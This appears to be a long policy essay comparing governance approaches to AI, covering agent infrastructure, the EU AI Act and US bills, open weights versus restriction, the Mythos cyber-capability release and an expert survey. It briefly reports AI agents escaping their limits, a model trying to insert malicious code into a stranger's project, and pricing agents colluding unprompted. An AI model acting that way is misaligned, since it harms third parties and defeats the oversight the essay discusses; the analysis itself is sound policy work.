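A population of agents has no release date, so its overseers have to work continuously. They act in response to an incident or a suspicious pattern, such as prices that rise together for no obvious reason. Most of them run marketplaces, payment systems or protocols, and courts and competition authorities deal with what they miss.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues describe shared systems outside the agents that would link an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it, shape how agents deal with one another, and help people detect and undo harm. They compare these systems to HTTPS, the protocol that lets a browser confirm that it has reached the right website.

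Suppose a supplier's agent offers to sell a company 10,000 pumps. Before replying, the company's system checks a credential that ties the agent to a registered firm and shows how much the agent may sell without a person's approval. Both sides record the offers and the information behind them. If the pumps never arrive, the company knows whom to sue and a court can reconstruct the deal. The marketplace can also withdraw the credential, so the agent cannot keep cheating other buyers under a new name.

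These records matter most when the fault is hard to locate. The supplier's agent may have relied on a false stock figure from a third agent, which ran on a model with a known tendency to invent numbers. Courts could place liability on the supplier, the operator of the third agent or the developer of the model. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would give victims a defendant who can afford to pay, but operators would have less reason to watch their agents unless courts could divide the blame.

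Stock exchanges' circuit breakers are a model for stopping automated trading in an emergency. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, provided the fall happens before mid-afternoon. An online marketplace for industrial parts could similarly suspend automated bidding after an abrupt change in price. But a circuit breaker only works if someone controls the market. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, describes agents that find one another across national borders through open registries, with nobody in charge of the whole system.

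Ruan studied the network around OpenClaw, software for running agents that individuals and organisations set up independently. About 770,000 agents had registered on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, though only 12% were active during the study period. A breach at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million access keys, and attackers circulated 1,184 malicious add-ons. Ruan checked the network against 64 functions from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of what keeps societies together, and found at most 19% of them, or about 12, in place. A checklist based on another theory would give a different score, and software agents may not need everything a human society does. The breach and the malicious add-ons are better evidence that nobody was looking after the network than the percentage is.

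Overseers also need to pool incident reports. If 100 companies each see one odd failure in a month, each may dismiss it as bad luck, while an agency that receives all 100 reports can see that the systems share a flaw. If companies had to report only catastrophic incidents, the agency would miss such patterns, because each failure is small.

Governments have produced guidance on agents but little law. In January 2026, Singapore published a framework for what it calls agentic AI, systems that plan several steps to reach a goal the user has set. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed 21 scholarly works and considered Singapore's framework the only formal one of its kind, with no equivalent in the European Union or the United States. Ruan's longer list includes an initiative on agent standards at NIST, the American standards agency, and a risk-management profile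 from the University of California, Berkeley. The difference depends partly on what counts as a framework. Ruan thinks these documents suit a company running its own agents, but that some provisions assume a single jurisdiction or a fixed human principal, and agents on the open internet may have neither.

Singapore's framework acknowledges that experts do not agree on what an agent is. A rule covering every program that can act over several steps would include much ordinary office software, but a rule limited to fully independent systems could be avoided by having a person click "approve".

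### Regulating what people do with AI

People who see AI as a general-purpose technology would mostly rely on existing regulators. A medical regulator would oversee AI in diagnosis, and a financial regulator would oversee AI in lending. These regulators would step in when someone puts AI to use in a setting where a mistake could do harm.

The EU AI Act takes this approach to most AI systems. It bans a few uses and sorts the others into high, limited and minimal risk. A system that screens job applicants is high-risk, so its provider has to test and document it and make human oversight possible. A system that buys pumps is not on the high-risk list. Both systems could use the same language model, but treating them differently is reasonable if the danger comes from the decision and not from the model.

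Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues attribute this design to the comparison of AI with electricity or steam power. They think that regulators who concentrate on particular uses pay too little attention to who controls the models and infrastructure that all the uses depend on. For example, a hospital can follow every rule about diagnosis and still have to rent its system from one of three companies.

Competition law is the usual remedy for this sort of dependence, but Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act goes much further. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a licensing system modelled on the one for national banks, with licences renewed every ten years. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and could not also run a search engine or a social network. It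 would have to bargain with a union and give workers' representatives a place on its board.

Her proposal would regulate companies, as some people who fear superintelligence want, but mainly because of concentrated markets and the position of workers. The framework does not define "AI company", which shows how hard it is to license a general-purpose technology. If most large firms build or adapt their own models, a supermarket could need a charter. Protecting workers in every firm that uses AI would instead require general employment law, such as a right to know when software has decided on a dismissal.

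American voters have been more interested in restricting data centres than AI models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that they approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in November 2026. A Senate bill whose provisions include protecting electricity customers from the costs of data centres cleared a procedural vote by 73 to 25. These measures treat AI as an industry that uses power and land, and they would apply equally to data centres used for other purposes, such as streaming films.

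Existing agencies can do all this only if they have enough capable staff. An inspector who has spent twenty years checking hospital equipment may not know how to test a model whose behaviour changes with the wording of a question. Part of Executive Order 14409 addresses this kind of public capacity by calling for more cybersecurity specialists in government and better access to defensive tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

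### What the laws and proposals attach to

Few of these instruments fit only one perspective. The EU AI Act regulates uses according to their risk and also places duties on providers of general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations on other grounds. More efficient training therefore weakens the Act less than it would weaken a rule with a fixed threshold. The table classifies the main instruments by what they apply to.

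| Instrument | Attaches to | Trigger | Overseer | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Uses of AI, and general-purpose models | Type of use; for models, 10^25 operations or designation | National authorities for uses, the Commission for models | Law since 2024, taking effect in stages |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of frontier models | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | State officials | In force since January 2026 |
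| Executive Order 14409 | Models | Classified tests of hacking ability | National Security Agency and other agencies | In force, but voluntary for developers |
| White House accord | Companies that signed | Signature | The companies and auditors they hire | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Developers and their models | Size of developer in the original bill | New regulator and independent verifiers | Proposed |
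| MONITOR Act | Models | Planned release of an advanced model | New regulator and independent verifiers | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Models, and the pace of development | Internal or public deployment; growth in capability | New regulator, with its own evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues quote a critic who said the package would let unsafe systems loose.

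SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, but they do not need permission to train or release a model. Its threshold applies to each model separately, so Anthropic could be covered because of its largest models without having to report to the state on a capable model that took less computing to train. California has since passed further AI safety laws, and its legislature returns on 7 December to consider the stronger plan that Wiblin describes.

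The White House accord covers the companies whose leaders signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as a set of largely voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The White House body that follows up on the accord, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI), has given developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors. The Director of National Intelligence leads the force, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026). The companies' promise to hire auditors is not legally binding, though the June shutdowns may have persuaded executives to avoid antagonizing the administration.

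All three congressional proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the oversight that the superintelligence perspective implies. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, because the regulator could limit how fast a developer's models gain capability and require a certain level of human oversight. In effect, the regulator could forbid fully automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists civil penalties, and emergency powers over models that pose an immediate danger.

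Apart from the emergency powers, most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in the summer of 2027, its main provisions would begin around the end of 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect that AI will be able to replace the best human researchers before then.

It is also uncertain whether Congress will pass AI legislation. By September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared House committees, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, but the president can veto what they pass. Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

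More existing law fits the general-purpose-technology perspective than either of the others, because rules on medicines, lending, employment and monopoly apply whether or not a firm uses AI. The superintelligence perspective has many voluntary promises but only a few laws that single out powerful models, and no US federal statute lets an official stop a training run because the model might be dangerous. That is a large gap for people who think the danger begins before release, though legislators are now debating detailed proposals to fill it.

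The instruments in the table cover the ecology perspective least. None of them gives agents an identity, sets rules for the markets where they interact, or makes anyone responsible for monitoring their behavior as a group. The closest bill in Congress is the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct NIST to write standards for tracking, verifying and controlling autonomous agents. Under ordinary law, the people behind the agents can be sued for fraud or breach of contract. Ordinary law works less well when nobody has done anything unlawful, as with the unprompted collusion that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found among pricing agents.

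## When a policy helps under one perspective and harms under another

A government could test frontier models, require identities for agents and hire more medical inspectors all at once, but some policies rule out others. A developer either lets everyone download a powerful model or does not, and a country cannot have both a few AI companies that officials know well and hundreds that compete. In such cases, a policy that protects people from a superintelligent agent may harm them if AI is a general-purpose technology, and a policy that suits an ordinary technology may be disastrous if AI turns out not to be one.

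### Open models, few developers and a single regulator

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, or weights. Anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and train it further. The company that buys pumps could use such a model without showing its contracts to the developer, and could keep using its copy if the developer raised prices. From the general-purpose-technology perspective, open release is protective because it supports competition and lets outside researchers study the model. But a criminal can download the same model and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer will not see this happen and cannot recall the copy. If the model is close to superintelligence, a single release could put it permanently beyond anyone's control.

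The number of developers poses a similar problem. If there are only five, officials can place evaluators in all of them, and the five might agree to pause. But if those five supply everyone else, they can dictate prices and pressure governments, and a flaw in one model reaches a large share of users. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this last risk to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when many computers shared the same weaknesses. They add that if only a few companies can build the best models, only those companies' researchers will have the deep access that safety research needs.

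A single regulator can gather all the evidence and order a halt quickly, which is valuable if a dangerous system might appear with little warning. But it is also easier for companies to win over or for a bad government to misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer several regulators, ideally competing ones, an arrangement they call polycentricity. That makes sense if mistakes are local and correctable. But if one careless developer could endanger everyone, everyone's safety would depend on the most lenient regulator.

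Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise can resolve these conflicts, and some compromises would satisfy neither perspective. For example, a rule that let only a thousand licensed firms download a model's weights would probably not prevent a leak, but it would still shut out small competitors.

### The case for resilience

Nonproliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear policy, means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers, restricting chip exports or banning open weights. Resilience is a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, which it must build before the harm occurs. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup is more resilient to a cyberattack, whether or not the attacker used AI.

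Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience instead of pursuing nonproliferation, which limits who can have capable models. They argue that the knowledge behind these models is already widespread and that any state can afford the training. As training gets cheaper, governments would need ever harsher measures to keep the limits effective. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule, and a country that has relied on keeping a model out of the wrong hands has few other defenses once somebody steals it.

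Narayanan and Kapoor see a further problem with making the model the main safeguard. Suppose a fraudster asks a model for a persuasive email to an employee of a large firm. A marketing department might make the same request, and the model cannot tell the two apart, because the harmful plan exists only in the fraudster's program. Developers could give the model more context, such as the user's search history, and let it decide whom to trust. But this would give AI systems more private data and more discretion, which conflicts with the goal of preventing them from becoming too powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve email filters, browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they would screen purchases of dangerous materials.

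They sort resilience measures into four groups:

1. Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building the capacity to respond, through research on risks, transparency from developers, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
3. Direct safeguards, including early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and incentives for defenders to use AI.
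4. Spreading AI and authority more widely, through competition, open models, broad access for defenders and polycentric regulation.

"AI as Normal Technology" sorts policies for resilience into four groups. It calls the first three "no regret" policies because they will help whatever AI becomes. It accepts that the fourth could make a superintelligent system harder to control. For now, it recommends pursuing the fourth group cautiously and preparing to change course if AI develops differently than expected.

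The "no regret" label fits most of the measures, but it is doubtful for incentives for defenders to use AI. These incentives would have AI agents working on the software that runs banks and power stations, and Mythos 5 has already tried to insert malicious code into a stranger's project. The promise to change course is hardest to keep for open models, since a government that regrets a release cannot undo it. Restrictions are easier to reverse in principle, but laws and agencies often outlast the reasons for them.

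### The case for restriction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is the best-known argument on the other side. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI. They propose deterrence between the great powers, stronger domestic production of chips and drones, and nonproliferation aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors.

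The case for nonproliferation starts from the claim that some fields favour the attacker. Someone who releases an engineered virus has to succeed only once, while the defenders have to identify the virus, develop a vaccine and distribute it to billions of people as the disease spreads. Software is usually easier to defend, because its owner can fix a weakness before anyone exploits it. But the operators of power grids and water systems often take a long time to install fixes, a delay known as patch lag. For both engineered viruses and attacks on this infrastructure, giving attacker and defender the same AI would help the attacker more, at least at first.

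Hendrycks and his co-authors would therefore have governments keep track of advanced chips so that smugglers could not supply rogue actors. AI companies would guard their weights and research secrets against theft, including by their own employees, and build safeguards into their models. Safeguards are useless if anyone can remove them, so Hendrycks and his co-authors rule out releasing the weights of a model with a virologist's expertise. They do not ask for a licensing system, so part of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of nonproliferation does not apply to them. They also regard nonproliferation as a way to gain time to build resilience, not as a substitute for it.

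Keeping advanced AI from terrorists needs less international agreement than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose, because the United States and China both want to do it and don't have to stop each other from building advanced AI. Cost is also an obstacle for a small group, though not for long. If training efficiency improves ninefold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, matching a training run that costs $140 million today will cost about $190,000 in three years. Restriction might then hold off a small group for a few years, and its value would depend on how governments used that time.

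Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also reject three rival strategies. They argue that leaving developers alone would let dangerous abilities reach anyone, that a moratorium would be hard to verify and enforce, and that one state's attempt to build superintelligence first and monopolize it would provoke the others. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project, and this threat might keep everyone from trying, a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

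Mistaking one future for another could do the most damage in deterrence. If AI is a general-purpose technology, a state that sabotages a rival's data centre may knock out hospital records and payrolls without preventing anything. The nonproliferation part of the strategy depends less on which perspective is right, because a model that anyone could download and that had an expert virologist's skills would be dangerous without being superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can intervene at each of those points. That is good advice, but it does not show that governments should let AI make an attack easier to plan.

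### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic faced such a choice about Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier relative of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

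Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available. It gave access to a group of large companies, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free usage so that they could look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that about 150 more organisations would join. The decision combined nonproliferation with resilience, because selected organisations got the model first and everyone who used their software would benefit from the repairs.

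Some people suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguished finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend.

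The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record in May was 262% above its 2025 baseline, but the organisations had also begun spending much more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch still concluded that if such a model were widely available, people would have to repair software much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

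Restriction could not give defenders much time. In UK AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, roughly matched a leading closed model from February on short hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on longer exercises. Open models were therefore four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months in earlier tests. With the same lag, they would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, though a model so far ahead of the trend might take longer to match. Uren (2026) stated the conclusion in his title, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated.

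A head start of a few months still helps if defenders use it, but many can't. The think tank IAPS warns in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that many systems remain unpatched for months or years, and that the people who maintain open-source and industrial software may lack money or access to models like Mythos. If open models catch up after six months and a water company takes a year to install a patch, attackers have six months to exploit the flaw. Publishing the patch may even help them by showing where the flaw is. IAPS wants governments to pay for finding flaws in open-source software and to extend programmes like Glasswing to industrial systems.

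Anthropic widened access in stages. In October, it offered its most capable models, with fewer blocks on security work, to professionals who qualified for one of three tiers.

### Normal for the economy, abnormal for safety

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) argued in May that much of the evidence fits the view of AI as a normal technology. More than three years after ChatGPT appeared, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs people had expected AI to threaten. But he thought AI's dangers might not fit that view. Cars never transformed themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses, he pointed out, but AI could quickly develop terrifying abilities if it can improve itself.

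Narayanan and Kapoor answered Thompson in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, he concluded that AI is abnormal and that this justifies extraordinary rules against selling products the government considers too dangerous. They accepted an important part of his case. Their argument about jobs depends on slow diffusion, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to redesign its work. Misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well people have prepared. Someone can therefore agree with them about jobs and still worry about cyberattacks as soon as next month.

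They then named three signs that a government's response is extraordinary: it restricts people because of harm that has not yet occurred, it burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the usual democratic process. The more of these signs are present, the stronger the justification has to be. All three were arguably present a month later, when the administration used export controls to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Officials acted on a danger they foresaw, the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, and Congress had no part in the decision.

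Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that such powers will grow. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on enriched uranium because it is hard to make. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equally good bottleneck for AI, so they think a government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask advocates of restriction to say in advance where they would stop. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang partly answer this with their red line on virology, and they would presumably say that advanced chips are a good enough bottleneck for keeping out rogue actors.

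There are historical examples on both sides. The American government once tried to keep encryption software from criminals. It restricted the software's export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But terrorists' use of dynamite led to a lasting expansion of federal surveillance, which the public accepted.

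Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite precedent is software that finds flaws automatically. For years, free tools have searched code on a scale no person could match, and they have helped defenders more than attackers because defenders know their own systems better. This precedent is reassuring about finding flaws, but less so about Mythos Preview, whose clearest advance was in writing exploits, and which found a flaw that such tools had missed millions of times.

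The two sides were closer on Mythos than their general principles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare and that restricted access might help in the short run, but they objected to relying on it. They also admitted that resilience is politically difficult because it requires Congress, many agencies, and thousands of schools, hospitals and utilities to act, whereas a president can restrict one company with an order. American government has been poor at getting so many institutions to act, so restriction may be the only policy carried out, even though it is less effective.

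### An example with invented losses

People who agree about every consequence may still want opposite policies if they disagree about how likely superintelligence is. Suppose a government can restrict powerful models, allow their wide release, or adopt shared measures that both sides accept, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The losses in this table are invented, and the last three columns give the expected loss for different probabilities that superintelligence is coming.

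| Policy | Loss if superintelligence is coming | Loss if it is not | Expected loss at 5% | At 25% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | 20 | 40 | 39 | 35 | 30 |
| Shared measures | 60 | 15 | 17.25 | 26.25 | 37.5 |
| Wide release | 100 | 10 | 14.5 | 32.5 | 55 |

Restriction still results in a loss of 20 if superintelligence is coming, because it may not fully work. The loss is 40 if superintelligence is not coming, because a few companies end up with too much power and other people miss the benefits of AI. Shared measures give warning of danger but do not prevent a release.

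If p is the probability that superintelligence is coming, the expected loss is

p × (loss if it is coming) + (1 − p) × (loss if it is not)

This gives 40 − 20p for restriction, 15 + 45p for shared measures and 10 + 90p for wide release. Shared measures become better than wide release when p rises above 5/45, or about 11%, the point where 15 + 45p = 10 + 90p. Restriction becomes better than shared measures when p rises above 25/65, or about 38%, the point where 40 − 20p = 15 + 45p. A person should therefore support wide release if they put the chance at 5%, shared measures at 25%, and restriction at 50%.

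The choice depends on the losses as well as the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation might make a catastrophe more likely, for example because no one would be prepared if a model were stolen. If the loss from restriction when superintelligence was coming were 70 instead of 20, shared measures would be better whether or not it was coming, and no probability could justify restriction.

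### Choosing without a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the whole calculation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. Superintelligence has no record of similar events and no accepted model, so an estimate is only somebody's judgement, and these judgements can differ by a factor of ten or more. The losses are just as uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

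"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it was not, and further measurements soon showed that it would miss. Nuclear war is different, because nobody can find out today whether one will happen in the next ten years.

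The AI Futures Project rejects the idea that society can set such risks apart and give them low priority. One good reason to reject it is that a government has to choose a policy before the research is finished. If it allows wide release and accepts the losses in the table, it is acting as though the probability were below 11%. The government only needs to judge whether the probability is below 11%, between 11% and 38%, or above 38%, rather than estimate it exactly. But serious people's estimates fall in all three ranges, which limits how much this helps.

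The asteroid example also shows the value of finding out whether superintelligence is coming. If its probability is 25%, the best policy in the table has an expected loss of 26.25. A government that could learn the truth before choosing would restrict AI if superintelligence was coming and allow wide release if it was not. Its expected loss would be 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 10 = 12.5, less than half as much. Narayanan and Kapoor dislike calculations of this kind, but this one supports their view that governments should treat reducing uncertainty as a main goal of policy, by funding research and monitoring how people really use AI.

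People can also choose without estimating probabilities, by picking the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best policy would have. Restriction has a regret of 0 if superintelligence is coming and 30 if it is not. For shared measures the figures are 40 and 5, and for wide release they are 80 and 0. Restriction's largest regret, 30, is the smallest of the three, so people following this rule would choose restriction.

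That result depends on the numbers too. If shared measures cost 45 instead of 60 when superintelligence was coming, their largest regret would be 25, and the rule would recommend them instead. Strangely, adding an option can also change the recommendation, even when that option is rejected. Suppose someone proposes a large subsidy for open models that would cost 150 if superintelligence were coming and bring a gain of 5 if it were not. Its largest regret is 130, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But it improves the best available outcome without superintelligence, which raises the largest regret of restriction to 45 while that of shared measures stays at 40. The rule therefore now recommends shared measures.

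### What an ecology column would add

The table omits the case where the main danger comes from many interacting systems. Restriction could then do more harm than it would with an ordinary technology, because nearly all agents would run on the same few models and could fail together. Wide release would also be worse, since nobody could trace many of the modified agents. Shared measures would do relatively well, because pooled incident reports can reveal a shared flaw.

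Suppose that in an ecology the loss is 60 under restriction, 50 under wide release and 25 under shared measures. A government that puts the chance of superintelligence at 40% and ignores the ecology would choose restriction, which has an expected loss of 32, against 33 for shared measures. If it gives half of the remaining 60% to the ecology, the expected loss rises to 38 for restriction and 36 for shared measures, so it would choose shared measures. Under the regret rule it would still choose restriction, but by a smaller margin, with a largest regret of 35 against 40 for shared measures. It would switch only if the loss from restriction in an ecology were above 65.

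Someone could reasonably choose other numbers. Open release does not guarantee variety, because most users may download the same free model, with the same faults. Giving each perspective its own column is also artificial, because more than one could be true. If Tomašev and colleagues are right that general intelligence could emerge from a network of agents, an ecology might turn into a superintelligence, and the incident reports would have to give warning of that too.

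### Attempts at agreement

In November 2025, people from the two most prominent opposing camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It came out of a July 2025 workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

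The statement defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. Both camps agreed that AI would be broadly a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that it would not be one if this happened within ten years. They disagreed about whether it would happen that soon. Narayanan and Kapoor thought nobody could build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would require long experience of the outside world. *AI 2027* predicted that progress would accelerate sharply once AI automated AI research.

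They also agreed on many policies. Nobody has solved alignment, so they thought people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not let current systems control anything critical, such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures and admit independent auditors, the law to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers, and governments to have experts who can follow what the companies are doing. Both camps thought a secret burst of rapid self-improvement could be catastrophic, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that it would lead to superintelligence. Both camps also agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because it helps defenders.

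Most of this substantial list would fall under shared measures in the table, but the statement doesn't address open weights, licences or a limit on the number of developers, which are the policies on which the two perspectives conflict. The two sides also no longer share one of its forecasts. In 2025 all the signatories thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, whereas the AI Futures Project now expects an AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027. If one side believes there is a year left and the other believes there are decades, they may agree that audits are useful but disagree about whether audits are enough.

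Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, look for agreement on aims instead of policies. They argue that people need any strategy to provide arrangements that let humans keep real influence as they live alongside AI, and enough stability between rival powers to build those arrangements. Few people in either camp would object to these aims, partly because they do not settle the hard choices.

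The lawyers Winter and Bullock (2026) make a more detailed proposal in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation now but prepare quickly so that they can regulate well later. They assume a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, but Winter and Bullock think some government oversight will be unavoidable, and that a capable agency takes years to build. Governments that wait until the danger is obvious may have to improvise an extremely complex public project at the last minute.

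Winter and Bullock's measures include confidential reports to government, published safety plans, audits, model tests, whistleblower protection and better security against the theft of model weights. Agencies would also have to recruit technical experts, which may require much higher pay. The proposal is "radical" in its budget, since they would spend almost without limit on anything that might help and does not slow innovation, even if there were a 95% chance that the money would achieve nothing.

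They take seriously the worry that a government with more capacity will misuse it. They think the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War showed officials using emergency powers against a company for taking lawful positions in a contract negotiation, so they left wider emergency powers out of their proposal. Better testing and better-informed staff are harder to abuse than those powers. They also suggest that officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

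The strategy does better than the shared measures in the table if it lets a government restrict AI in time. Suppose this preparation reduces the loss from 60 to 35 if superintelligence is coming. Shared measures with this preparation are then the best choice for any probability from about 7% to 62.5%, and they also have the smallest maximum regret, at 15. If the warning comes too late to act on, the loss stays at 60 and the earlier thresholds apply. The case for optionality therefore depends on how fast AI improves, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before weakens it, because the plan needs years of recruitment.

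The argument for mandatory incident reporting grew stronger in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI all disclosed that AI agents had escaped their limits. Mackenzie Arnold (2026) of LawAI, where Winter and Bullock also work, said afterwards that voluntary reports were no longer sufficient. He called for mandatory reporting, powers to investigate, and more information about how companies use models internally.

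Someone still has to decide when to move from preparation to restriction. Winter and Bullock favour if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. The signatories of the joint statement were working on measurements that could show which future is coming. An if-then rule based on such a measurement could bind both camps, provided they agreed on it before either knew which policy it would trigger.

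## Whether the choice of words and pictures changes decisions

If pictures of AI drive policy, changing someone's picture should change what they support. But the preference could also come first, since a person who already dislikes regulation may find it convenient to think of AI as ordinary software. A picture could shape what experts believe, what the public supports or what governments do. These are separate claims, and evidence for one does little to establish the others.

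### Tool or agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for an estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

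They rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the statements were closely connected.

| Statement, in brief | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools with no goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate the catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
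| We can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, and people who agreed with one of the last two tended to agree with the other. Field concludes that experts see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Experts who saw AI as a tool wanted general AI sooner and knew fewer AI safety terms.

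However, the groups overlap a good deal. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstate them, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The correlations are also modest. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25²).

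The survey also did not test Dafoe's three perspectives, because none of its nine statements was about populations of AI systems or the slow spread of a technology. One respondent, who fits neither of Field's groups, wrote that the main misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI, when it could come from harms to society that accumulate slowly.

The correlations cannot show which belief came first. Someone who thinks of AI as software may conclude that an off switch will work, but someone who is already worried may read about AI safety and learn to think of AI as an agent. A person's job could also explain both beliefs. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in AI safety, where they would have encountered the vocabulary and the worry at the same time.

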